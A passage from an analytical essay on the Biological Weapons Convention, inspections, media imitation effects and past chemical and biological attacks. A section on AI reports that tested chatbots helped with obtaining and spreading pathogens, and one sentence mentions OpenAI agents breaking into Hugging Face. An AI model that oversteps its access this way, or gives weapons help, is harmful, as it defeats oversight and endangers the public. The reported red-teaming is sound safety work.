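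The objection that the protocol would miss cheating had some support among people who wanted inspections. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, convened a panel of industry experts and weapons inspectors, who found that the draft provided too few inspectors and too little time at each site. The panel wanted specialists who would compare building plans with the actual rooms, watch staff at work and take samples when something looked suspicious. But inspections that thorough would also have intruded more on drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The United States complained that the protocol was both too weak and too intrusive, which left almost no version it could have accepted.

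That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people. If the FBI was right to blame Bruce Ivins, the anthrax came from an American defence laboratory doing protective research, which the Convention allows. Inspectors looking for a secret state programme would probably have found nothing wrong there.

### Members, accusations and the talks of 2026

Comoros and Kiribati became the Convention's 188th and 189th members in 2025, according to *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a CBW Events daily report on the negotiations in Geneva. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have never signed. But the most serious suspicions concern four members. In April 2025 the US government reported that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran still intended to work on biological agents for offensive purposes,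 and that some Chinese activities raised concerns.

Russia makes similar accusations. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of its Security Council, said that the United States and NATO were breaching the Convention through more than 300 medical laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) points out that he offered no documents. In 2022 Russia made a formal complaint to the UN about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it for an investigation. Most governments didn't believe the charge. Without a standing body of inspectors, however, governments have no routine way to disprove false accusations and can dismiss true ones as propaganda.

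In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its subjects include verification, scientific advice and help for poorer members, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. It failed to finish its work in December 2025. The members' annual meeting the following week opened and closed in a day after Russia raised the same procedural objections as in each of the two previous years, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

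CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that negotiators had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, at least provisionally, by the end of the August 2026 session. The figure overstates their progress, because the agreed parts bind nobody unless the members adopt the whole report. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Exporting countries wanted to keep the right to refuse sales of biological equipment, and importing countries wanted to be able to challenge those refusals. Members disagreed even about the voluntary Tianjin guidelines for scientists. The United States proposed deleting the reference to them, while China, which had wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines, would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

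Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered about moving the work to a different forum, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026), and a review conference follows in 2027. Even if states agree, inspections would not come soon, because the draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation but leave verification to a further working group.

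### Disgust, usefulness or capability

Bentley argues the taboo deserves more credit than analysts usually give it. They tend to say states avoid biological weapons because disease is hard to control and can spread back to the attacker, and because an attack might provoke retaliation. She thinks this ignores a widespread disgust at deliberate infection, which enters the body unseen and which victims cannot run from. In her view, COVID-19 strengthened the disgust by showing people what a biological attack might look like. She points to American strategies of 2022 and a British one of 2023 that treat international norms as a main defence. She also argues the exposure of the Soviet programme strengthened the taboo, since other governments condemned the programme and the United States did not resume its own.

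These documents show what officials consider proper, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of a norm, but they are little evidence of what restrains a government tempted to cheat. The American decision not to resume its program is also weak evidence that the norm restrains governments, because the United States had given up biological weapons partly for strategic reasons that still applied. The Soviet case shows that a government can condemn these weapons in public while employing thousands of people to make them.

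Cross and Carus dispute Bentley's explanation. They count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900. Most of the programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Only Japan used such weapons on a large scale, in China during the Second World War. They conclude that governments lost interest mainly because the weapons had little military use, and that governments can easily renounce weapons they don't want. Their numbers support them in one respect, since the treaty did not bring an immediate decline. The number of active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the Convention came into force. Several later programmes ended when the regimes that ran them fell.

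Cross and Carus also find that states often had no clear plan for these programmes. Some began because influential scientific advisers pressed for them, including Frederick Banting, the Canadian co-discoverer of insulin, and George Merck and Ira Baldwin in the United States. These advocates knew that germs could in theory become weapons but had only vague ideas about how an army would use them. After 1945 most programmes belonged to security services interested in assassination. Cross and Carus therefore expect sabotage, assassination and attacks on farming rather than a biological arms race. If they are right about the scientists, professional norms matter a good deal at the start of a programme, because a government may never take up the idea if its leading biologists refuse to promote it.

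Their conclusion has two weaknesses. First, they admit that in most cases nobody knows why a government started its programme, which makes it hard to rank motives with any confidence. Second, a weapon's usefulness depends partly on the norm. An army that must hide a weapon cannot train openly with it, publish a doctrine for it or threaten anyone with it, so the weapon will look useless. Price made the same point about poison gas between the wars. Low military value probably explains more than disgust does, but the ban helps keep that value low.

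McCauley and Payne see danger in a taboo on use that leaves capabilities in place. They build on an argument by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in the 1960s that arms control should limit the weapons most likely to provoke a war, because governments can count capabilities but can only guess at intentions. The Convention does outlaw possession, but after 2001 there was no prospect of inspections, and governments worked instead on strengthening the rule against use, for instance by giving up the right they had reserved under the Geneva Protocol to retaliate in kind. McCauley and Payne think this leaves states afraid of one another's laboratories and tempted to strike first. They want to keep the taboo and add inspections.

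The 2003 Iraq war is the best evidence for their fear. American leaders justified the invasion partly by biological weapons that turned out not to exist, and Iraq had no trusted way to prove it had none. But since they wrote, no one has used suspected biological weapons to justify another war, apart from Russia in Ukraine. Nor have the weapons spread as they predicted. Cross and Carus put the number of suspected state programmes at a historic low. That count calls for caution, because by their own account Western agencies missed most of Japan's wartime programme and grossly underestimated the Soviet one.

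McCauley and Payne argue that relying on states to uphold a taboo is increasingly irrelevant if individuals and groups can get the weapons themselves. Bentley concedes that breaking accepted norms may be part of what terrorists want, but replies that none has yet carried out mass biological violence. The difficulty of such an attack could explain that record just as well as disgust does. Military objections to these weapons also matter less to private attackers. Generals worry that a disease will infect their own troops, but an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible may not. Cross and Carus think that only apocalyptic groups would want to cause a pandemic, and say that exhaustive searches have found no such group today.

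McCauley and Payne are right about the gap, but state inspections would close only part of it, since a person working alone would not be on any list of sites to visit. They also describe a proposal from University of Maryland researchers that fits private actors better. It would create a worldwide system to license scientists doing the most dangerous work and have colleagues review their projects in advance. That would cover an insider like the one the FBI described and give coworkers someone to report concerns to.

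### What imperfect inspections can do

In arguing against the protocol, the United States assumed that inspections are worth little if a cheat can evade them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even imperfect inspections disrupt a weapons programme. A laboratory that expects inspectors has to hide equipment, move staff and split up its work, and people who cannot talk freely to each other make slow progress.

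Iraq is the best test of whether inspections work. It signed the Convention in 1972 but ran a secret programme disguised as pharmaceutical research. UN inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War with far wider powers than the protocol would have given, and for four years they failed to prove what Iraq had done. They made progress when suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and the inspectors had its main plant destroyed the next year. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no sign of a revived programme. The inspectors missed a great deal but still helped to end the programme, though sanctions and military defeat helped them.

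Inspections achieved less in Russia. In 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open biological sites to visits, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Western experts never got into the main military laboratories. Inspections seem to disrupt programmes when the host cannot send the inspectors away. A protocol would have applied to governments that could, so at best it would have achieved what inspections did in Iraq.

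### Extending the ban to AI

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised people who follow the treaty, because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised members to spend less time on the proposal's details and to use the political opening.

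Little has come of the idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a researcher who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the United States submitted no working paper explaining it. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again only in the last paragraph of his speech, without connecting it to AI. Eight months later, American negotiators were questioning the words "legally-binding".

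Software might detect that a country's declarations don't match its scientific papers or purchases, much as suppliers' records exposed Iraq's program. But it would not remove the difficulty that defeated the protocol. Weapons research looks almost the same as civilian research from outside, so someone would still have to visit the laboratory to tell which it was.

AI companies made a different proposal. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. On 23 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the UN Security Council by video to begin with limited deals, such as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a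 ban*.

For governments, a ban on AI-enabled biological weapons would mostly repeat existing law. The Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", including those designed by an AI system, and Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw private biological weapons. A new agreement would add something if it required governments to make developers test their models and prevent the models from helping attackers, which no treaty does now. That requirement would also hold companies in different countries to the same minimum standard.

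In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), James Lewis says he thinks agreement is out of reach, because rivals make such deals only when they fear the same thing and agree that they must deal with it. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into a generation of treaties, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. He doubts that Russia or China will talk seriously, and suspects that China might join talks to slow American progress. He would keep the UN and company executives out of any negotiation, since every extra participant makes agreement harder. He also argues that AI makes biological weapons easier to design but not easier to use.

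Lewis is persuasive about limits on AI development, which would require the leading countries to give up a great deal. A ban on helping private attackers would require much less of them, since no government loses an advantage when another country's extremists fail. The Security Council, including China and Russia, adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in 2004, although relations among the major powers were better then. Hostile powers also agreed to the Convention, after one of them had given up its biological weapons without waiting for the other. Lewis says that biological weapons have been used only in two minor attacks, which overlooks Japan's wartime attacks and the anthrax letters. His strongest point is that a pledge means little without the means or the will to keep it, as the Soviet programme showed.

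UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, favours a broader approach. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published in November 2026, Khotcholava argues that biological threats now range from AI-enabled ones to attacks on agriculture and equipment, and that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover them all. Cross and Carus expect governments to attempt this broader approach. But negotiators who spent a week in August arguing over a few percent of a text may find a narrow rule on AI easier to finish.

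### What an unverified ban adds

Even without verification, the ban gives governments a basis for criminal law. The Convention obliges each member to prohibit these weapons on its own territory. Britain passed such a law in 1974, but the United States waited until 1990. These laws let police arrest someone for making or keeping a weapon, long before an attack. They also mean that a technician who finds a colleague making a biological weapon can report a serious crime. By contrast, the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's embryos had misgivings but no obvious authority to tell. Many governments have been slow to act, however. Only 54 had reported to the Resolution 1540 committee by its first deadline, and some of those reports were cursory.

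The ban also sets a public standard, and one sign of its influence is that states violate it in secret. Cross and Carus find that only the United States and Egypt ever publicly disclosed a biological weapons capability while they had one. Hiding a programme costs money and limits whom it can recruit. The standard also gives suppliers a reason to refuse sales. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries formed in 1985 to control chemicals, extended its controls to biological equipment after the discovery of Iraq's programme. McCauley and Payne note that its rules are voluntary and that Russia is not a member. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes how poorer countries' resentment of such controls has helped stall the Geneva talks.

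Finally, a ban gives governments grounds for sanctions, including against individuals. The clearest recent example concerns chemical weapons. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories that it said had helped develop the poisons used against Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Naming scientists ties their reputations to a state's crime, which might deter young chemists from joining such laboratories. But these sanctions came eight years after Skripal was poisoned, and they may have little effect on scientists who never travel or bank abroad.

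## News coverage and imitation, from hijackings to chatbots

Publicity can ruin a chemist who wants a respectable career, but some private attackers want publicity more than anything else. Journalists control much of it, and most democracies have no law on how they cover attacks. If some people imitate what they see in the news, editors could prevent attacks by changing what they print. Researchers have good evidence of imitation for suicide, conflicting evidence for mass shootings, and little more than one captured memo for biological weapons.

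### Successful hijackings and their imitators

The sociologist Robert Holden looked for imitation among hijackers in *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986). He built a mathematical model in which each hijacking could temporarily raise the rate of further attempts, and applied it to attempts in the United States between 1968 and 1972, before airports had metal detectors. Successful diversions led to more attempts to divert planes, and successful ransom hijackings led to more ransom attempts, but failed attempts had no such effect.

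Holden used the dates and outcomes of hijackings, so the role of the news is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, since most hijackers had no other way of learning about each other. The difference between successful and failed hijackings is more useful, because it suggests that imitators cared whether the crime seemed to work, and newspapers can influence that impression.

### The Vienna subway

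Vienna opened its subway in 1978, and suicides on it became much more common from 1984. The city's newspapers covered them prominently and dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention sent journalists guidelines explaining how such reports could prompt imitation and suggesting other ways to cover the subject. The big papers soon switched to short items on inside pages, or printed nothing.

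*Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (1998), by Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck, reports that suicides and attempts on the subway fell by more than 80 percent between the first and second halves of 1987. They stayed low until the study ended in 1996.

A before-and-after comparison in one city is weak evidence by itself. The numbers were small, and guidelines introduced when suicides are at a peak may seem to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway. Later work makes the Austrian result more believable. Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck (2007) estimated that Austria as a whole had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 149. The effect was clearest in regions where newspapers cooperated most. In 2020 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies from several countries in the *British Medical Journal*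 and found that suicides rose by 13 percent in the weeks after news of a celebrity's suicide. When reports mentioned the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 percent. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect.

The content of a news report about suicide matters more than whether it appears, and details of method seem especially harmful. But applying this to mass killing is risky. Many suicidal people are undecided, and a crisis may pass if nothing prompts them to act. Someone planning a biological attack would need months at least, so a rise in suicide risk that lasts a few weeks is weak evidence of how coverage would affect them.

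### Mass shootings

Sherry Towers and colleagues applied a model similar to Holden's to American shootings in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015). They used records of mass killings (at least four people killed) from 2006 to 2013 and a longer series of school shootings. Each mass killing with a gun raised the chance of another for about 13 days on average and led to at least 0.30 further incidents. Each school shooting led to at least 0.22. They found no contagion among shootings in which at least three people were shot but fewer than four were killed. Towers and colleagues suggested that these shootings usually get only local coverage, which would fit with news coverage causing the contagion, but they did not measure coverage.

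Others have tried and failed to reproduce the result. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) re-examined mass killings from the same years and concluded that the clusters were no tighter than chance would produce. In *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (2021), James Alan Fox and colleagues added the missing variable, news coverage, by modelling mass public shootings since 2000 together with the volume of news about them and letting each influence the other. Shootings greatly increased coverage, but coverage had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards. Their results also seem to rule out strong short-term contagion from one shooting to the next.

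The economists Michael Jetter and Jay Walker reached the opposite conclusion from American television news. They compared ordinary days with days when natural disasters elsewhere displaced coverage of shootings on ABC's evening programme, and found that less coverage led to fewer shootings in the following week. Their method is better than a simple count at separating cause from effect. But they included any incident in which at least four people were shot, and many of these were quarrels or gang violence, which seem unlikely to be inspired by the evening news. Towers and colleagues had also found no contagion among the less deadly shootings. The short-term effect is therefore unproven and, if it exists, probably small.

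Fox and colleagues deliberately left out imitation that takes years, which is better documented. By 2015 the magazine *Mother Jones* had counted 74 plots and attacks in the United States inspired by the 1999 Columbine school massacre, 21 of which were carried out. Some of these offenders would surely have attacked anyway, following a different example. Still, they studied an earlier attack and modeled their plans on it, as a biological attacker might. Statistical models that look for clusters over days or weeks would miss such cases.

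### What newsrooms agreed to

The World Health Organization (WHO) has published guidance on reporting suicide since 2000. The WHO asks journalists to keep such stories off the front page, leave out the method and location, avoid presenting suicide as a solution, and tell readers where to find help. It also encourages stories about people who got through a crisis, and Austrian research published in 2010 linked such stories to a fall in suicides.

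Campaigners have asked for similar restraint with mass shooters. Tom and Caren Teves founded No Notoriety after a gunman killed their son in a Colorado cinema in 2012. They ask the media to use a killer's name and picture as little as possible and to focus on the victims. A police training centre at Texas State University runs a related campaign, Don't Name Them. In 2017 nearly 150 researchers and police professionals signed a letter supporting the idea, which Lankford and Eric Madfis summed up in the title of their 2018 paper, *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else*. Some shooters have said they wanted to be famous, and withholding their names takes away part of that reward.

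Many journalists object to leaving out shooters' names. Publishing a name can bring forward witnesses, end rumours about innocent people and let reporters trace how the offender got a gun. The campaigners answer that most of this is possible without repeating the name for weeks. But nobody has shown that leaving out names reduces shootings, because no large country's media have done it consistently enough to test the effect.

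New Zealand came closest to a test of limits on coverage. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. That May the country's five main news organisations, RNZ, TVNZ, MediaWorks, Stuff and NZME, agreed on rules for covering his trial. They would limit coverage of statements promoting white supremacist or terrorist ideas, and would not quote his manifesto or show symbols or gestures that he or his supporters made in court. Each editor kept control over what to publish.

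The agreement was never fully tested, because the gunman pleaded guilty in March 2020 and there was no trial. He also chose not to speak at his sentencing that August, where the court set its own limits on live reporting. The editors also had the help of the law. New Zealand's censor had banned the video and the manifesto, and a court jailed a Christchurch man for 21 months for sharing the video. The editors did, however, settle their rules before competition over a particular story made agreement difficult.

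### How well journalists comply

Compliance with suicide-reporting guidelines depends on continuing work with newsrooms. In Australia, where a government programme trained journalists, researchers led by Jane Pirkis scored suicide reports against the national guidelines. The average score rose from 57 percent in 2000–01 to 75 percent in 2006–07. In the United States, guidelines had existed for more than a decade when the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, yet many outlets still published details of the method. David Fink and colleagues (2018) counted 1,841 more suicides than expected in the next five months, an increase of nearly 10 percent. They could not separate the effect of the reporting from that of the death itself.

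Naming mass shooters remained normal. Nicole Dahmen found that newspapers' front-page photographs after three American school shootings between 2007 and 2015 showed the killer 16 times as often as any individual victim. Dahmen and colleagues surveyed 1,318 newspaper journalists and found that most supported covering perpetrators.

There is also no penalty for breaking the guidelines. A newspaper that leaves out a detail may lose readers to one that prints it, so each editor has a reason to wait for the others to leave it out first, much like a DNA seller deciding whether to turn down a customer. Agreement was easier in Vienna, which had only a few large papers, and in New Zealand, which had five main news organisations, as it had been among the physics journals in 1940.

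### Al-Zawahiri's memo

After the Taliban fled Kabul in 2001, *Wall Street Journal* reporters acquired a computer that al-Qaeda had used. It held an April 1999 memo to the group's military chief from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later became the group's leader. Discussing chemical and biological weapons, Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easily people could make them. Western officials had been giving such warnings for years. In November 1997 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax an attack would need.

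The memo is the best evidence that public warnings can give people the idea of using a weapon, but it is only one man's account of his own motives. Al-Qaeda almost certainly knew about the Tokyo sarin attack of 1995, which made headlines worldwide, and al-Zawahiri may have exaggerated the enemy's fear to win support for his project. The group's biological programme never produced a usable weapon.

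Anthrax hoaxes may be a second example of news coverage leading to imitation. FBI investigations of suspected biological incidents rose from 22 in 1997 to 112 in 1998, and almost all were false alarms or hoaxes. The rise followed heavy coverage of the February 1998 arrest in Nevada of two men suspected of having anthrax, which turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. People who sent the hoaxes had learned from the news that the word "anthrax" could get a building evacuated. But they were imitating the threat, which takes no skill, so the hoaxes are weak evidence of how many people would try to make a real weapon.

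### Publicising the difficulty

In Paxton's collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that if stories of easy weapons attract attackers, hearing about failures might put them off. She thinks defences are too weak to discourage attackers, so she proposes dissuasion, which means convincing them that an attempt would not be worth making for what it was likely to achieve. Her earlier research on the Soviet, American and Iraqi programmes found that even well-funded teams struggled for years, because much of the necessary skill is hard to write down and is lost when teams break up.

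Holden's findings on hijackings lend this some support, since failed hijackings inspired no imitators. There is also current evidence to publicise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks using either a mid-2025 AI model or the ordinary internet. Only 5 to 7 percent of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants often said that YouTube had helped them most.

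Messages meant to dissuade attackers have to stay general, because an official who explains exactly why past attempts failed also tells the next group what to fix. The messages must be true as well, and facts about AI go out of date quickly. A campaign based on what novices could do with a 2025 model might be wrong within a year, and people who caught one false reassurance would doubt the rest.

Many of the people best placed to explain why mass-casualty attacks are difficult have reasons to emphasize how easy they could be. Biosecurity researchers need funding and attention, and AI companies publish assessments of how dangerous their models might be. In December 2025 OpenAI called its GPT-5.2 model "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. Regulators and customers need such warnings, but an attacker who reads one may believe that the difficult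 part is over.

A group with a budget and a choice of weapons might give up on biological weapons after hearing how often others have failed, but someone already fascinated by disease might take the difficulty as a challenge. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet attacks are extremely rare. Most people with the skill evidently don't want to use it for an attack, so skill can't be the only barrier. With so few attacks, nobody can measure how much of a barrier it is.

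### The New York Times investigation of 2026

In late April 2026 The New York Times published Gabriel Dance's investigation *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Scientists, some of them hired by AI companies to test their products, gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed obtaining, making and spreading dangerous agents. Other papers, including Malaysia's The Star, reprinted it.

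The Times named the companies behind several of the chatbots, described the subjects of some answers and quoted a few phrases, but it left out a good deal. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the microbiologist David Relman asked the newspaper to withhold the name of a pathogen and other specifics because he feared they could inspire an attack. He also would not say which chatbot he had tested, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, supplied several of the conversations but withheld others because he thought they were too dangerous to share.

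Omitting the pathogen protected the public, but omitting the company's name protected the company, because readers could not direct their anger at it or take their business elsewhere. Relman said that the company added safeguards after his tests but that he thought they were insufficient, and nobody outside could check.

Withholding evidence also lets the accused companies dismiss it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm, and readers could not check this. The Times partly solved the problem by showing the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios of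 Mount Sinai compared a virus to a Swiss watch, which an amateur could not take apart and put back together, but he too worried about experienced people using AI.

Critics argued that the information was already on the internet and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible text was very different from what someone would need to act. The article reported these objections, but they concern the size of the danger, not whether the article should have appeared in that form. The scientists themselves worried that news reports could draw "a road map for bad actors", in the Times's words. Esvelt went ahead because he believed companies can't fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it.

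But experts can warn a company privately, as people who find software flaws usually do, and publish after the company has fixed the problem or refused to. Google's spokesperson told the Times that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, which suggests that at least some of the danger had passed by the time the article appeared. Public exposure adds pressure on companies that ignore private warnings. To create that pressure, reporters need evidence that a model gave dangerous help and that the company did too little about it, but they don't need to describe the help.

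Judged by the suicide guidelines, the article handled the most dangerous detail well and the rest less well. It withheld the pathogen in Relman's case but outlined several of the chatbots' ideas for spreading an agent or choosing a target, which a strict editor would have cut. It said fairly early that most experts thought a catastrophe unlikely, but left the practical obstacles, including research that found chatbots not especially helpful for making a virus, until near the end. The headline mentioned neither point. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) had already observed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within any malicious person's reach, and one of their examples came from the Times's own opinion pages.

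### Whether it changed any law

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed the main bill on the subject in February 2026, before the Times published its investigation. The bill would require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace it partly to a recommendation by a national commission on biotechnology. In June, five weeks after the investigation, heads of AI companies and many scientists wrote to Congress in favour of such checks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, mentions the Times's findings only as background to the letter.

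*Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the senator's office, gives the letter as the reason for his inquiry to the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers updated in November, cites the letter but not the Times. Many of the broader AI bills that autumn had another cause. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links the flurry of proposals particularly to the summer's break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

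In September, OpenAI backed bills as protection against biological weapons, including the Web of Biological Data Act, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. When the act's sponsors introduced it in June, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) instead presented it as a way to give American researchers better data and keep the country ahead.

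Politicians cite journalism when it helps them. NC Political News' *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* describes how two senators used a Wall Street Journal report about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to support an earlier bill. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Foushee and Thompson (2026), cited "recent investigations and reports" linking chatbots to shootings and suicides in a letter demanding action from OpenAI and Google. The April Times investigation may have made that letter easier to sign or kept the subject in legislators' minds, but there is no sign that it started or changed a bill. It did influence specialists. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), an analysis for a research network on extremism, starts from the Times report.

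### Do editors still control what spreads?

In 1987, a handful of newspapers could change what most of Vienna read. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them during upload, but other copies still circulated. The man who killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 wrote that the Christchurch video had inspired him. He streamed his own attack on Twitch, which cut him off within two minutes, but viewers had saved the footage and millions watched it elsewhere. New Zealand's newspapers could not have prevented that. Online groups that treat mass killers as heroes know their names and manifestos regardless of what the press prints.

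This objection is strongest for people already in those groups. People who aren't looking for such material still learn of attacks mostly from ordinary news or posts that repeat it, and an attacker who wants a whole country's attention needs mainstream coverage. A newsroom norm can therefore still reduce the attacker's reward and keep some people from coming across the idea. Chatbots make this second effect more important. A reader in 1999 who got the idea of a biological attack from a news report still had to find out how to do it. If an AI system can help with that, the idea becomes a larger part of what a would-be attacker lacks.

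An editor also can't control how others retell a story. La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a shortened Spanish version of the Times article, kept the chatbots' most alarming suggestions but dropped the research finding that the technology gave novices little help with the complex work. When the Wall Street Journal ran its own investigation of chatbots and biological threats in July, The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING* (2026) passed it on to a religious audience under a headline about ChatGPT providing sensitive bioweapon information. Retellings tend to keep the frightening part because that is why people read them. The first newsroom can't restore the caution that later versions drop, but it can keep a detail that no reader needs out of those versions by not publishing it.

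## Private chemical and biological attackers, and what AI changes, 1984 to 2026

Publicity may give people the idea of a biological or chemical attack, but very few have acted on it. Most of what researchers know about private attackers comes from three cases: a religious commune in Oregon in 1984, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, and the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Three attacks

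In autumn 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh from a nearby commune had contaminated the food. The commune was in a long dispute with the county over land, and its leaders hoped to make so many voters too sick to vote in November that their own candidates would win. Nobody died. The plotters avoided more lethal agents partly to escape notice, according to James Revill's *Past as Prologue?* (2017), a study of why private groups do or don't take up chemical and biological weapons.

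Rajneesh's chief aide, Ma Anand Sheela, led the plot. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse, ran the commune's medical services, whose licensed laboratory could legally buy bacteria. About a dozen members knew something of the plans, but none went to the authorities. State health officials blamed the outbreak on restaurant workers' poor hygiene. The truth came out a year later, after Sheela had fled to Europe and Rajneesh publicly accused her. The United States belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, but Congress had not yet made it a crime for a private person to possess a biological weapon, so prosecutors relied on a law against tampering with consumer products. Sheela served about two and a half years in prison.

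Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill people, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that his followers would survive a coming final war. In February 1990 voters rejected all 25 of the sect's candidates for parliament, and within months it was trying, unsuccessfully, to use biological weapons. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, counting later deaths. In *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, a survey from about 2004 of research on terrorist motives, Jeffrey Bale and Gary Ackerman point out that the sect usually attacked for practical reasons, despite its prophecies. In Matsumoto it wanted to harm judges who were hearing a land case against it, and in Tokyo it hoped to disrupt a police raid.

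Several of the killers belonged to professions with strong norms against doing harm. Ikuo Hayashi, who released sarin on one of the trains, was a heart surgeon and later described hesitating as he looked at the passengers. But Asahara taught that killing people could save their souls from worse sins, so a believer could see murder as a kindness. Many members helped build the sect's chemical plant without knowing its purpose, and those who did know had reason to keep quiet, because the sect murdered critics and defectors. The police first suspected a Matsumoto man whose wife was in a coma from the gas. Japan had outlawed biological weapons in 1982 but had no law against making sarin until April 1995. The government hanged Asahara and twelve followers in 2018.

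Anthrax letters sent to news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. Investigators thought he wanted to save his vaccine research by showing that the country needed it. No court tested the evidence, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The first letters told readers to take penicillin, so the sender may not have wanted many deaths.

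If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he had no accomplices who could report him, although he had told colleagues and counsellors things that alarmed them. By then American law banned private possession of biological weapons, as did his profession and his employer, but his job gave him lawful access to anthrax. The FBI had spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million.

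Investigators therefore began with the wrong suspects in all three cases. Professional training also failed to restrain a nurse, a surgeon and probably a microbiologist, though three failures don't prove that such training is useless.

### Why there have been so few

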